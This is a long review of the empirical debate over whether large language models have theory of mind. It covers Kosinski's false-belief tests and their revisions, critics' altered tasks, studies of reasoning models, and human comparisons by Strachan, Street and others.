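# The empirical debate over Michal Kosinski's claim that language models have theory of mind

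## What Kosinski claimed and how he tested it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict behaviour. People use it when they hide a birthday present, because hiding it makes sense only if another person's knowledge can differ from their own. Children usually acquire the ability at around four or five, and *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) places it at the core of what defines people as human. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a computational psychologist at Stanford's Graduate School of Business, suggested in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that some machines might have it too. He gave children's tests to large language models, which are systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and the newest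 models passed nearly all the tests.

According to Gilson (2023), in *Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans*, Kosinski wrote 20 test stories for early versions of OpenAI's GPT models, but the models did poorly and he shelved the idea. He tried again with the latest releases in January 2023 and got what he called "an insane performance level". Much of the argument since then has been about the tests themselves.

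### Sam's popcorn and John's cat

Kosinski used false-belief tasks. Each is a story in which a character believes something the reader knows to be untrue, followed by a question about what the character thinks or will do. Psychologists favour such stories because they distinguish children who consider what the character believes from children who just report the facts. If the character's belief were true, both would give the right answer.

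In an unexpected contents task, a container's label does not match what is inside. In Kosinski's example, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see into it, so after reading the label she should believe that it holds chocolate. Kosinski gave GPT-3-davinci-003, a model from November 2022, three prompts to complete, each worded so that the first word of the completion would show whether the answer was right. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees what it is full of, so the right word is "popcorn". The second ends with "She believes that the bag is full of", and the right word is "chocolate". Because mentioning a belief might hint that it is wrong, the third tests the same belief indirectly, saying that Sam is delighted with her find because she loves eating a certain food. The model assigned the right word a probability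 of 100%, 99% and 82%, respectively.

In an unexpected transfer task, better known as the Sally-Anne test, someone moves an object while its owner is away. For example, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work. John comes back not knowing that the cat was moved, so he should look for it in the basket. Davinci-003 gave "basket" a probability of 98% and also correctly identified the box as the cat's actual location.

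Kosinski then gave the model these stories one sentence at a time. On the indirect prompt about Sam's belief, "popcorn" was the likelier word at first, because the story opens with a bag of popcorn. The two words evened out at about 50% as the story introduced the label and Sam's unfamiliarity with the bag. "Chocolate" rose to about 80% after the sentence saying that she could not see inside, then fell to roughly zero when she opened the bag. In John's story, Kosinski added an episode in which Mark moves the cat while John is watching, to rule out the simple rule that people look where they last put something. The probability that John would search the basket dropped from 80% to 10%.

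He also shuffled the words in each of the two stories 10,000 times. The model produced the right pattern of three answers for only 3% of the shuffled popcorn stories and 11% of the shuffled cat stories, compared with the 12.5% expected from random guessing. Word counts alone were therefore not enough for the model to answer correctly. But shuffling destroys every phrase along with the plot, so this test cannot show whether the model follows the story or reacts to stock phrases in it.

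### Sixteen answers to a task

A more serious gap in the February 2023 tests was that every scored story contained a false belief. A model that had learned only that the character in this sort of story is wrong could have scored full marks. By August 2023, Kosinski had added true-belief controls to *Theory of Mind Might Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. These are versions of a false-belief story, minimally changed so that the character should now believe the truth, for instance because Sam looks into the bag or John sees the cat change places.

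A task in the final design grows in steps:

1. It starts from one false-belief scenario.
2. Three true-belief controls bring the number of scenarios to four.
3. Reversed versions of all four, with popcorn and chocolate (or basket and box) trading places, make eight.
4. Each scenario comes with two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief, which makes 16.

A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly. Kosinski wrote 40 such tasks, 20 of each kind, for a total of 640 prompts.

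A model that chooses at random between the two candidate words gets each prompt right half the time, so it passes a task with probability (1/2)^16, or once in 65,536 tries. Under the February 2023 rule, with three prompts and two versions of each story, the probability was (1/2)^6, or once in 64. Even that was too low for luck to explain a score above 90%, so the controls are mainly useful for detecting fixed strategies.

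A model that reports the facts correctly but repeats the label whenever a prompt concerns belief would pass both the false-belief story about Sam and the reversed version. It would fail the "open container" control, where it would answer "chocolate" even though Sam can see the popcorn, and the "informed protagonist" control, where Sam has learned what the bag holds. Because one wrong answer fails the whole task, this model would solve no tasks. A model that reports the facts even when a prompt concerns belief would also solve none, because it would fail the false-belief story.

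A more selective rule, such as "repeat the label unless the story mentions looking or telling", could still pass the test. It is unclear when such a rule stops being a trick and becomes a crude version of theory of mind.

### The scores, and the six-year-olds

Kosinski ran the battery on 11 models and published the results in October 2024 as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). GPT-1, GPT-2 and the small GPT-3 models solved no tasks. Davinci-003 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5-turbo each solved 20% of the 40 tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%.

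GPT-4 solved 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Dolan (2025), in *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability*, attributes the gap to the extra demands of following several places and actions in the transfer tasks. That may be right, but in the first preprint davinci-003 did better on the transfer tasks, solving all of them and 85% of the contents tasks.

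Across the 11 models, scores on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.98. Kosinski reads this as a sign that one factor, such as an ability to detect false beliefs, drives both. The inference seems weak, because almost any two tests of reading comprehension would probably correlate strongly among these models. At least five of the 11 scored zero on both kinds of task, and the rest differ enormously in general language ability.

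The paper's best-known claim is that GPT-4 matched six-year-old children. The children's figures come from a meta-analysis of 178 earlier studies, which scored children much less strictly. A child typically answered a multiple-choice question, often a yes-or-no one, with dolls or drawings to help, and did not have to get 16 linked answers right. Under Kosinski's rule, six-year-olds might well score below 75%, particularly as he cites research on errors that children of four to six make when a belief is true. The stricter scoring puts GPT-4 at a disadvantage in the comparison. However, the children's figure is an average over many children, while GPT-4's is one system's score on many short written texts, and it doesn't measure how the system would cope with the rest of a six-year-old's social life.

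The age assigned to a model also depends on which children it is compared with. In February 2023, Kosinski used data from a different study and rated davinci-003 as equal to nine-year-olds. The following month, he revised the paper to use the meta-analysis instead and rated the same model as equal to seven-year-olds, although its score had hardly changed.

### How the claim changed

Kosinski posted seven versions of the preprint between February 2023 and November 2024. The scores fell as the test became harder.

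| Version | What counted as solving a task | Davinci-003 (November 2022) | GPT-4 (June 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Six answers, false-belief stories only | 93%, "nine-year-old" | Not yet released |
| August 2023 | False-belief story, three controls, all reversed | 35%, "three-year-old" | 90%, "seven-year-old" |
| October 2024 (PNAS) | The same scenarios, all 16 answers | 20%, "three-year-old" | 75%, "six-year-old" |

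Davinci-003 solved about 90% of the original items. After Kosinski corrected the stories on his reviewers' advice, it solved 60%, and only 20% when he included the controls, in which the character's belief is correct. GPT-4's score fell less, from 95% to 75%, and Kosinski takes this as evidence that its answers are robust.

That is a fair reading of GPT-4's results, but it considerably weakens the original claim about davinci-003, the model that had prompted it. On the revised battery, davinci-003 did only as well as three-year-olds, who mostly fail such tests. If GPT-4 had not come out in the meantime, the new results would have given little support to the paper's February 2023 title.

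Kosinski also softened his wording. The first preprint stated that recent models "possess the ability to impute unobservable mental states to others", with a warning to interpret the results cautiously. By August 2023, he had changed "may have" in the title to "might have" and was calling emergence an "intriguing possibility". The PNAS title contains no claim, and its abstract refers to a "ToM-like ability" (ToM stands for theory of mind) that may be an "unintended by-product" of better language skills. However, the abstract of Kosinski's last preprint version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, still describes theory of mind itself, rather than a ToM-like ability, as perhaps emerging "spontaneously".

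### The argument for emergence

Emergence here means that an ability appears as a by-product of training for something else. Kosinski's argument begins with the training text, which is human writing full of people who believe different things. To understand a sentence such as "Virginie believes that Floriane thinks that Akasha is happy", a reader must keep the three minds apart and see that Akasha may in fact be miserable. A system that has to predict such text would do better if it kept track of who believes what.

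Kosinski went further in his interview with Dolan. He argued that people draw on reasoning, personality and emotion when they produce language, so a system that predicts their words must also model those processes. He concluded that language models are "in essence, models of the human mind".

Kosinski also draws a parallel with human development, in which theory of mind goes along with language ability, arrives late in people who have had minimal exposure to language, and correlates with taking part in family discussions and reading fiction about mental states. He cites precedents in machines as well, since networks trained to process images learned to count without anyone intending it, and language models picked up translation and arithmetic. Finally, he saw no indication that anyone had engineered theory of mind into these models, and no research showing that anyone knew how, so if the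 ability is there, it presumably arose by itself.

The first part of this argument persuasively shows that theory of mind would help a model predict words, but not that training produces it, because training would equally reinforce any simpler pattern that predicted the next word just as well. Most of the support for Kosinski's claim therefore has to come from the test scores.

The last step is the weakest. The three davinci models in the first preprint were all the same size by the estimates Kosinski used, yet their scores rose from about 30% to 70% to 93%. Something other than size must have changed between them. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suspect that it was explicit training on such tasks.

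### Three explanations, and an open question

Kosinski considers three ways a model could have solved his tasks. It might have recalled answers to similar stories in its training data, though he argues that it would still have had to adapt them to the controls and reversals. It might have succeeded by chance or by using surface patterns in the wording. Or it might have tracked the characters' mental states. He accepts that recall and surface patterns probably explain some of the correct answers, and claims only that the third explanation is worth considering for the rest. The psychologist Tomer Ullman altered two of the tasks and found that davinci-003 failed the new versions. Kosinski replies that a few chosen failures cannot establish how often a model succeeds.

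In the early preprints, Kosinski made a bolder argument. If models pass these tests by using unnoticed language patterns, he argued, then psychologists must ask whether people do the same, and decades of research on children come into doubt. This seems too quick, because a test can be a good measure for one population and a poor one for another, and four-year-olds pass without first being trained on a large part of the internet, as the models were.

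Kosinski treats whether a machine that tracks beliefs in stories really has theory of mind as a separate question, and he is more careful with it than his first title suggests. He discusses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following written instructions. Searle concluded that a computer, which also only follows instructions, understands nothing. Kosinski agrees that there is no understanding in the room, but he thinks the room resembles a single neuron rather than a whole network.

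Kosinski imagines a perfect working copy of a Chinese speaker's brain in which a tiny Chinese Room replaces each neuron. He would credit the copy with understanding and theory of mind, even though none of the operators inside knows any Chinese, but he would not credit a single room with either. In his view, the ability must appear somewhere between the single room and the full copy, and a language model also falls somewhere in that range. As for whether current models have reached that point, he writes, "We leave it to the reader to answer this question."

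Critics can object that the copy of the brain deserves credit because it duplicates a brain, which a language model does not do, and that placing both on one line assumes much of what is in dispute. Kosinski claims only the possibility. He told Gilson in April 2023 of ChatGPT, "I don't claim that it's conscious." His practical point holds either way: a machine that can anticipate what people believe will be better at advising them, settling their quarrels and deceiving them.

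## Altered tests and the charge of shortcuts

Kosinski allows that surface patterns explain some of the models' correct answers, but his critics suspect that they explain most of them. They call a surface pattern in a test a shortcut if it lets a model answer correctly without the ability the test should measure. To look for shortcuts, they make a small change to a false-belief story that reverses the right answer, then check whether the model's answer changes too.

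### Sam's transparent bag

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) appeared in the same month as Kosinski's first preprint. Ullman wrote four altered versions each of the stories about Sam's popcorn and John's cat. He gave them to davinci-003, which he calls GPT-3.5, using the same set-up as Kosinski.

In the first altered story, the bag is made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". Sam still reads the "chocolate" label, but she can now see the popcorn. Even so, GPT-3.5 completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 95%. The other alterations either give Sam or John another way to know the truth or ask about a different character.

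| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability when asked what the character believes | Probability on the second, indirect prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | Chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% | 63% |
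| The cat's containers are transparent | First container | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | First container | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | First container | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | First container | 99% | 54% |

The model preferred the wrong answer in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was the indirect prompt about the transparent bag, where it preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported a failure on this prompt too, but later found that a stray double space in his text had tipped the answer to "chocolate".

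Some of these stories are fairer tests than others. When Mark phones John about the cat, the story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, so it is unclear what he knows. The model's prediction that Sam would believe a false label she had just written is harder to excuse. Ullman also says he tried more cases than he describes, but he doesn't report how many the model passed.

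### One failure against many successes

Ullman uses an analogy to argue that a handful of failures matter even if the model passed nearly all of Kosinski's original stories. Suppose a machine correctly answers 100 questions such as 5 × 5 and 3 × 7, then fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be a mistake to average these results and conclude that the machine multiplies with over 99% success. The single failure is more informative than all the successes, because a machine that had learned the general procedure could multiply larger numbers, while one that had memorised the times tables could not.

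The argument is good, but it depends on why the model failed. Someone who knows how to multiply can still get 213 × 261 wrong by forgetting to carry a digit. Similarly, a model might be able to track beliefs but misunderstand something else in the story. Much of the later work on altered tasks is designed to distinguish this kind of mistake from an inability to track beliefs.

Ullman also thinks researchers should presume strongly that a model lacks theory of mind until the evidence shows otherwise. People attribute intentions even to the wind, so they are likely to see minds in chatbots too. He declined to publish a systematic set of altered stories because future models could train on it, but he expected some later model to pass his alterations anyway. Even then, he argues, one could doubt that the model has theory of mind and still trust the tests for children, because people judge minds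 partly by the process behind the behaviour. For example, it isn't rude to ignore a recording of "have a nice day" triggered by a sensor.

This makes his scepticism very hard to overturn with test scores, although evidence about a model's inner workings could still do it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in 2024 Zhu and colleagues gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could decode the character's belief separately from the true state of affairs, which is some evidence that the models keep the two apart. However, the classifiers might give similar results for a model that had only learned to pair the character with the label, so it would be useful to run them on stories with transparent bags.

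### From eight stories to 183 questions

Eight stories are too few to show how common such failures are. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) reports a much larger study, in which none of 15 models did well on all six kinds of test. Google's Flan-T5-xxl got 96% on questions about the feelings of triangles and circles that act like characters in a film. On logical questions about who knows or thinks what, no model beat the 63% it would have got by always giving the most common answer. GPT-4 got 74% of the questions about social blunders right, but it answered every question correctly for only 27% of the stories.

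For the sixth test, they took Kosinski's early false-belief stories and wrote up to four altered versions of each, following Ullman. They also added versions of the unexpected-contents stories in which the label is correct. The full set has 183 questions, 110 on unexpected contents and 73 on unexpected transfer.

On the original transfer stories, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly. It scored 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move, and 68.8% when the question concerned the person who moved the object. It scored 0% when the containers were transparent and when "on" replaced "in". These percentages rest on a small number of stories, but a model that guessed between two places would get about half of them right, so a score of 0% means that something was leading GPT-4 to the wrong answer.

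Davinci-002, from January 2022, had scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the same two alterations. These scores don't show that the older model understood more, because a model that just reports where the object is will pass both alterations. Davinci-002 may have been doing this some of the time, since it was worse than GPT-4 at the original false-belief stories. Scores on an altered task are therefore informative only when compared with scores on the original story.

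Shapira and colleagues also compared Kosinski's stories with 30 from ToMi, an older set of computer-generated transfer stories that sometimes omit or repeat information. They reworded the ToMi stories to match Kosinski's format and counted a story as solved only if the model answered every question correctly. GPT-4 solved 87% of Kosinski's stories but 52% of the ToMi ones, and 20% when the questions also covered what one character thinks another believes. The corresponding scores for Davinci-003 were 87%, 21% and 10%. Davinci-003 was nearly always right about where the object was and where it had been at the start, but it answered only about 62% of the questions about a single character's belief correctly. The ToMi stories seem to measure the relevant ability more directly than the transparent-container stories do, since they require no special knowledge of materials.

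The "Clever Hans" of the paper's title was a horse that seemed to be good at arithmetic but was picking up slight hints from its owner. The horse got the right answers, and could go on getting them for as long as the hints were there. Shapira and colleagues think that language models pick up hints in the wording of the tests, and they suggest several:

- Kosinski's stories resemble one another closely. A bottle of beer with a "wine" label and a hard drive of audio files with a "video files" label appear in sentences of almost the same structure.
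- People rarely write down the obvious, so models may come to expect surprises. A character who sees popcorn and believes it is popcorn makes a dull story.
- Developers train newer models to be helpful, which may lead the models to treat every detail as important, including a label that Sam cannot read.

These are plausible guesses, though Shapira and colleagues don't test them separately. They say that nobody can test a claim of emergence without access to the training data. They also hold that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have the ability in general, which is a rather strict standard, since many people would not meet it either.

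### White swans and regattas

Kosinski replied to Ullman in *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks*. He argues that finding a few tasks a model cannot solve doesn't prove that it can solve none, just as finding a few white swans doesn't prove that there are no black ones. Nor does it show what proportion of tasks the model can solve. He adds that even a well-designed study could not prove that models lack theory of mind. Models can also fail for reasons unrelated to theory of mind. Underprivileged children once failed an item on an intelligence test because they did not know what a regatta was, and davinci-003 may have failed because it did not understand transparency.

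The complaint that there were too few altered tests was fair when Ullman's eight stories were the only evidence, but it is much weaker against 183 questions. Kosinski cites the study by Shapira and colleagues among those that found abilities resembling theory of mind in language models. The study did find some, but its main conclusion was that they are not robust.

The swan comparison also leaves out part of Ullman's point. He was asking whether the successes came from a general ability, and which stories a model fails matters more to that question than how many it fails.

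Kosinski's "informed protagonist" control covers one of the alterations, and in his worked examples GPT-4 gave the right answer 99.6% of the time for Sam and 100% for John. It was less reliable on the "open container" control, where it gave "chocolate" in 11.5% of its completions. But GPT-4 scored 75% on a test that had no transparent containers and no cats sitting on boxes, the two alterations on which Shapira and colleagues had found that it scored zero.

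*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) makes a case similar to the reply's regatta argument. It argues that the models learn about the world only through language and have never seen a transparent bag, so it is harder for them to infer that Sam can tell what is inside. But a lot of writing mentions windows and glass jars, and Ullman's story states that the contents are visible. Researchers can test whether the lack of visual experience makes the inference harder.

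### What GPT-4 was missing

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2025), Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues modified 14 of the transparent-container stories from Shapira and colleagues by adding one missing piece of information at a time. In one of the original stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which of the two she loves eating. Pi and colleagues ran each version of each story 20 times, using GPT-3.5 from March 2023 and GPT-4 from June 2023.

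| What the story adds | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 37% | 40% |
| She looks carefully at the container before reading the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
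| She looks and visualises what is inside | Not tested | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | Not tested | 27% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so the errors probably didn't come from not knowing the word. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped a little. GPT-4 did well only when the story said that she recognised the contents.

The last two rows are checks on whether the extra sentence helped just by mentioning Anna's mind, or by putting more words between the label and the question. Each seems to account for part of the improvement, but neither comes close to 90%.

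Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because it changed its answer when given the missing fact, even though their added sentences made the stories no more similar to Kosinski's originals. This supports Kosinski's general point that a failure can come from a single weak step, but not his view of which step was weak. GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who looks at something knows what it is, and that inference is arguably a central part of theory of mind, as Pi and colleagues themselves say. The successful version also leaves little to infer. Once the story says that Anna recognised the ice cream, GPT-4 has hardly anything left to do except connect what she knows with what pleases her.

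Ullman's argument assumes that the alterations are trivial for people, but Pi and colleagues mention that the human participants in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* also did relatively poorly when the container was transparent. If people struggle with this version too, a model's failure on it is weaker evidence that the model has no theory of mind.

### Reasoning models

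The models in all these studies date from 2023 or earlier, before developers began to release reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in written steps before answering. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested the reasoning models Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. Because newer models might have seen Ullman's stories in training, the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles.

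They report scores for seven of the eight alterations, with two questions each, so the maximum is 14 points. Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without. GPT-5 scored 9.5, and the other two scored 9 each.

The three points that Claude lost without reasoning were all half-points, which the scoring allows for answers that are nearly right or that a model corrects when asked to explain them. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes the label himself. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake would believe the label, "nike shoes", but corrected this when the researchers asked why. De Haan and colleagues interpret such results to mean that reasoning makes a model more consistent at finding solutions it could already find, and does not give it a new ability.

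Every model except GPT-5 scored zero on two of the altered stories. In the first, Lin moves Adu's flower from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium while Adu is at school. In the second, Lin moves a flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. GPT-5 got half marks on the first and zero on the second. GPT-4 had failed the same two alterations completely in 2023.

de Haan and colleagues suggest that the changes are trivial only for someone who can picture the room. People imagine the scene and "see" the flower, while a model has to work it out from the words. That may be part of the explanation, and it would fit with the models' good scores on a see-through shoe box, where the story says explicitly that the contents are visible.

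But a simpler possibility is that the stories are ambiguous. They say that Adu enters the room and doesn't know what happened while he was away, but not that he looks around, as John does in Ullman's version with the cat on the basket. A reader could reasonably answer that Adu will look where he left the flower, and the paper gives no human scores to show whether people answer differently. However, in its reasoning about the chest, Claude described the story as a "classic false belief task", as one would expect if it had recognised a familiar plot and stopped checking the details. The study has only one story for each alteration, so it cannot show which explanation is right, and the gap between 10 and 7 points is also too small to be strong evidence.

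De Haan and colleagues reproduce larger, more worrying results from Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues (2025), who tested models on a reworded version of ToMi with both false-belief and true-belief questions. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 100% of the false-belief questions right but only 36% of the true-belief ones. With more reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false beliefs but fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true beliefs. A growing bias toward treating the character's belief as false would produce this pattern. The full o1 model improved on true beliefs with more effort, from 37% to 49%, so the pattern isn't universal, but it suggests that longer reasoning can sometimes strengthen a shortcut.

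Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Ullman's alterations on later models. The closest is a LessWrong post, *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, which reruns part of FANToM, a 2023 test built on conversations that people join and leave. Its strictest score requires a model to correctly answer every question about who knows or believes what in a conversation, across several formats. GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. In the rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. People scored 87.5. The rerun used a fifth of the original material and a different grading method, so the comparison with 2023 is rough.

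The models did better when they could choose between two stated beliefs than when they had to list everyone who knew something, whereas people scored about the same on every format. Part of the remaining gap between models and people may be due to flaws in the test. In one conversation, Elena hears a story that Nina misses, and a character later greets Nina as Elena. The model answered that he believes Nina knows the story. This was marked wrong, even though he appears to have mistaken her for Elena.

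## Comparisons of models with people

Kosinski compared GPT-4 with children who had taken different tests under easier rules. James Strachan and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, May 2024), giving models and people the same questions and marking their answers the same way. They also tested more than the understanding of false beliefs, which is only a small part of how people think about other minds.

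### Five tests and three models

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B that October and November. Each model took each test 15 times, each time in a new chat so that it had no memory of earlier attempts. About 50 people took each test, and follow-up experiments brought the number of human participants to 1,907.

| Test | Task | GPT-4 against people | GPT-3.5 against people | LLaMA2-70B against people |
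|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Predict where someone will look for an object that moved while they were out | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Irony | Decide whether a speaker means what they say | Better (0.00) | Worse (−0.17) | Worse (−0.42) |
| Hinting | Work out what a speaker wants from an indirect remark | Better (0.00) | No clear difference (0.00) | Worse (−0.20) |
| Strange stories | Explain why a character says something untrue | Better (+0.13) | No clear difference (−0.06) | Worse (−0.13) |
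| Faux pas | Say whether a speaker knew the fact that made a remark hurtful | Worse (−0.40) | Worse (−0.80) | Better (+0.10) |

The figures in brackets, which the paper labels Z, appear to be the typical gap between a model's score and a person's, on a scale where full marks is 1. GPT-4's lead on irony and hinting was therefore tiny. Presumably it was statistically significant because a few people made mistakes and GPT-4 made hardly any.

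People and the language models all scored close to full marks on false belief, but Strachan and colleagues doubt that the task was equally hard for both. To work out where a character thinks an object is, a person has to set aside what they know about where it really is, whereas a language model may have no viewpoint of its own to set aside. If so, a character's belief is no harder for the model to follow than any other detail of the plot.

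All the tests except irony were publicly available, so the models might have been trained on them. The researchers therefore wrote new items with the same logic but different content: three for false belief, four for strange stories, five for faux pas and six for hinting. A model that had memorised the published items should do worse on the new ones. Only GPT-3.5 on faux pas clearly did, and its score on the published stories was already so low that memorisation is unlikely to have helped. Both LLaMA2-70B and people did better on the new hinting items than on the published ones. This check is fairly convincing for hinting and strange stories, where the answers are open-ended. The researchers acknowledge that it is weaker for false belief and faux pas, because those stories share a fixed structure, and a model that had learned the structure would not need to remember the details.

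### Jill's curtains

A faux pas is a remark that hurts someone because the speaker doesn't know or has forgotten something. In one of the stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. Four questions follow. The first two are whether anyone said something they shouldn't have and what it was, the third checks understanding of the plot, and the last is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The researchers scored only the last question, for which the correct answer is no in every story.

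Both GPT models recognised that the remark would hurt Jill, but they mostly answered the last question by saying that the story didn't give enough information to tell. Only two of 349 responses stated that the speaker knew. Strictly speaking, the models' answer was defensible, since the story doesn't rule out that Lisa knew and was being cruel. But 92% of people gave the expected answer, probably because best friends seldom insult each other on purpose.

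Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's errors. GPT-4 might be unable to infer what Lisa knew. It might produce the right answer but rate it no higher than the alternatives. Or it might identify the right answer as the likeliest but not commit to it, perhaps because OpenAI trains its models not to state things they cannot support. To test these explanations, the team asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time. GPT-3.5 improved but still failed on about 9% of the items.

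This result alone would not prove much, because "didn't know" was still always the right answer, and a model that gave it for every story would get full marks. LLaMA2-70B may have got its near-perfect score this way. So the team wrote six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one story, Amanda runs into Michael at a school reunion. He was an awkward boy who wrote poetry, but he has changed a lot since.

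- In the faux pas ending, Amanda tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he won't be there.
- In the neutral ending, she asks Michael where the bar is.
- In the ending that implies knowledge, she asks whether he still writes poetry.

Nine hundred people each answered a question about one version of one story, and each model answered every version 15 times. Both people's and GPT-4's answers shifted with the ending. GPT-4 gave unsure answers in 42 of 90 neutral cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people. Being unsure is arguably the better response there, since a neutral ending gives no evidence either way.

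LLaMA2-70B gave the answer "didn't know" more often for the faux pas ending than for the neutral one, so the story had some effect on its answers. But its answers didn't distinguish the neutral ending from the one in which the speaker plainly knew. It also answered that someone had made an offensive remark in every story, even when the remark was a question about the bar. People gave that answer for 19% of the neutral stories, and GPT-4 gave it for 15%.

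The first test alone could have misled both sides of the debate. A sceptic would have concluded that GPT-4 could not work out what Lisa knew, although it could. The low scores that Shapira and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on social blunders may partly have the same cause. An enthusiast could have claimed that LLaMA2-70B understands social blunders better than people do, but the model leaned towards "didn't know" whatever the speaker said.

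There is good evidence that GPT-4 made a correct inference but did not state it. The explanation for this caution is more of a guess, because the team had no version of GPT-4 without OpenAI's safety training to compare it with.

Strachan and colleagues concluded that the models' behaviour is "consistent with the outputs of mentalistic inference in humans", but not that the models reason as people do. They suggested that GPT-4 may be able to make such inferences but does not make them spontaneously to reduce uncertainty, as people do when deciding how to treat someone.

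### What the referees objected to

The team added some of the most useful experiments during peer review. The first version of the manuscript covered only the GPT models, according to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, which contains the referees' reports and the replies to them. The team added LLaMA2 because one referee objected that nobody could properly replicate work on closed systems that keep changing.

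The same referee agreed with ChatGPT about the manuscript's example at the time, a story in which it is unclear whether Uncle Tom knew that a pie was an apple pie. Only 78% of people had given the official answer. The researchers replaced the example with Jill's curtains.

A second referee, an expert on theory of mind, pointed out that the right answer to the faux pas questions never varied. That comment led to the stories with three endings. The referee also wanted tests that depart from the usual plot. In the referee's example, Anna leaves her purse with Beth, and the side pocket contains concert tickets. Beth thinks about taking the tickets out, but moves them to the front pocket only after Anna has come back. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket.

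In response, the team tested the models and 757 people on four of Ullman's alterations. The GPT models did badly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed two of the four. People had trouble when the character could learn the truth only after returning to the room, as with a transparent container. This strengthens the suspicion that those stories are ambiguous.

The referee replied that the models still did much worse than people, and added that the original stories also require physical understanding, since a reader has to realise that Sally cannot see into a room she has left. Both points are fair. The referee still opposed publication, arguing that the Sally-Anne test suits four-year-olds "who have not seen 10,000 of these examples and memorized them". A third referee thought the paper too cautious and wanted the abstract to say that GPT-4 had conclusively shown human-level theory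 of mind. The published abstract does not make that claim.

### "I think that you believe that she knows"

In *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning about beliefs about beliefs. They count the thinker's own mental state as the first order, so "I think that you believe" is second-order and "I think that you believe that she knows" is third-order. Earlier studies found that most adults can follow at least five orders.

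The researchers wrote seven stories of about 200 words. Each story came with ten statements about mental states, one true and one false for each order from the second to the sixth, and ten factual statements of matching complexity. They collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK, each of whom read one story and judged one statement. The researchers tested Google's models, including Flan-PaLM, in February 2023, GPT-3.5 in December 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024.

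| Order | GPT-4 correct | Flan-PaLM correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Third | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Fourth | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| Fifth | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| Sixth | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

GPT-4's lead over people at the sixth order is the paper's most striking result, but one of its least secure. Each percentage comes from 14 statements in four slightly different conditions, or 56 answers. The lead therefore amounts to six answers and is not statistically significant, while people's lead at the fifth order is significant.

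The researchers scored people by the majority answer to each statement, so a score of 82% means that the majority was right about 82% of the statements. A majority vote tends to hide individual mistakes, so these scores do not describe a typical adult, and GPT-4 would probably have looked better next to a single person.

Oddly, both people and GPT-4 did worse at the fourth order than at the fifth. Street and colleagues speculate that people switch to a different mental process at the fifth order, and that GPT-4 learned the pattern from human writing. A few confusing fourth-order statements would be a simpler explanation, though the researchers checked those statements for abnormalities and found none.

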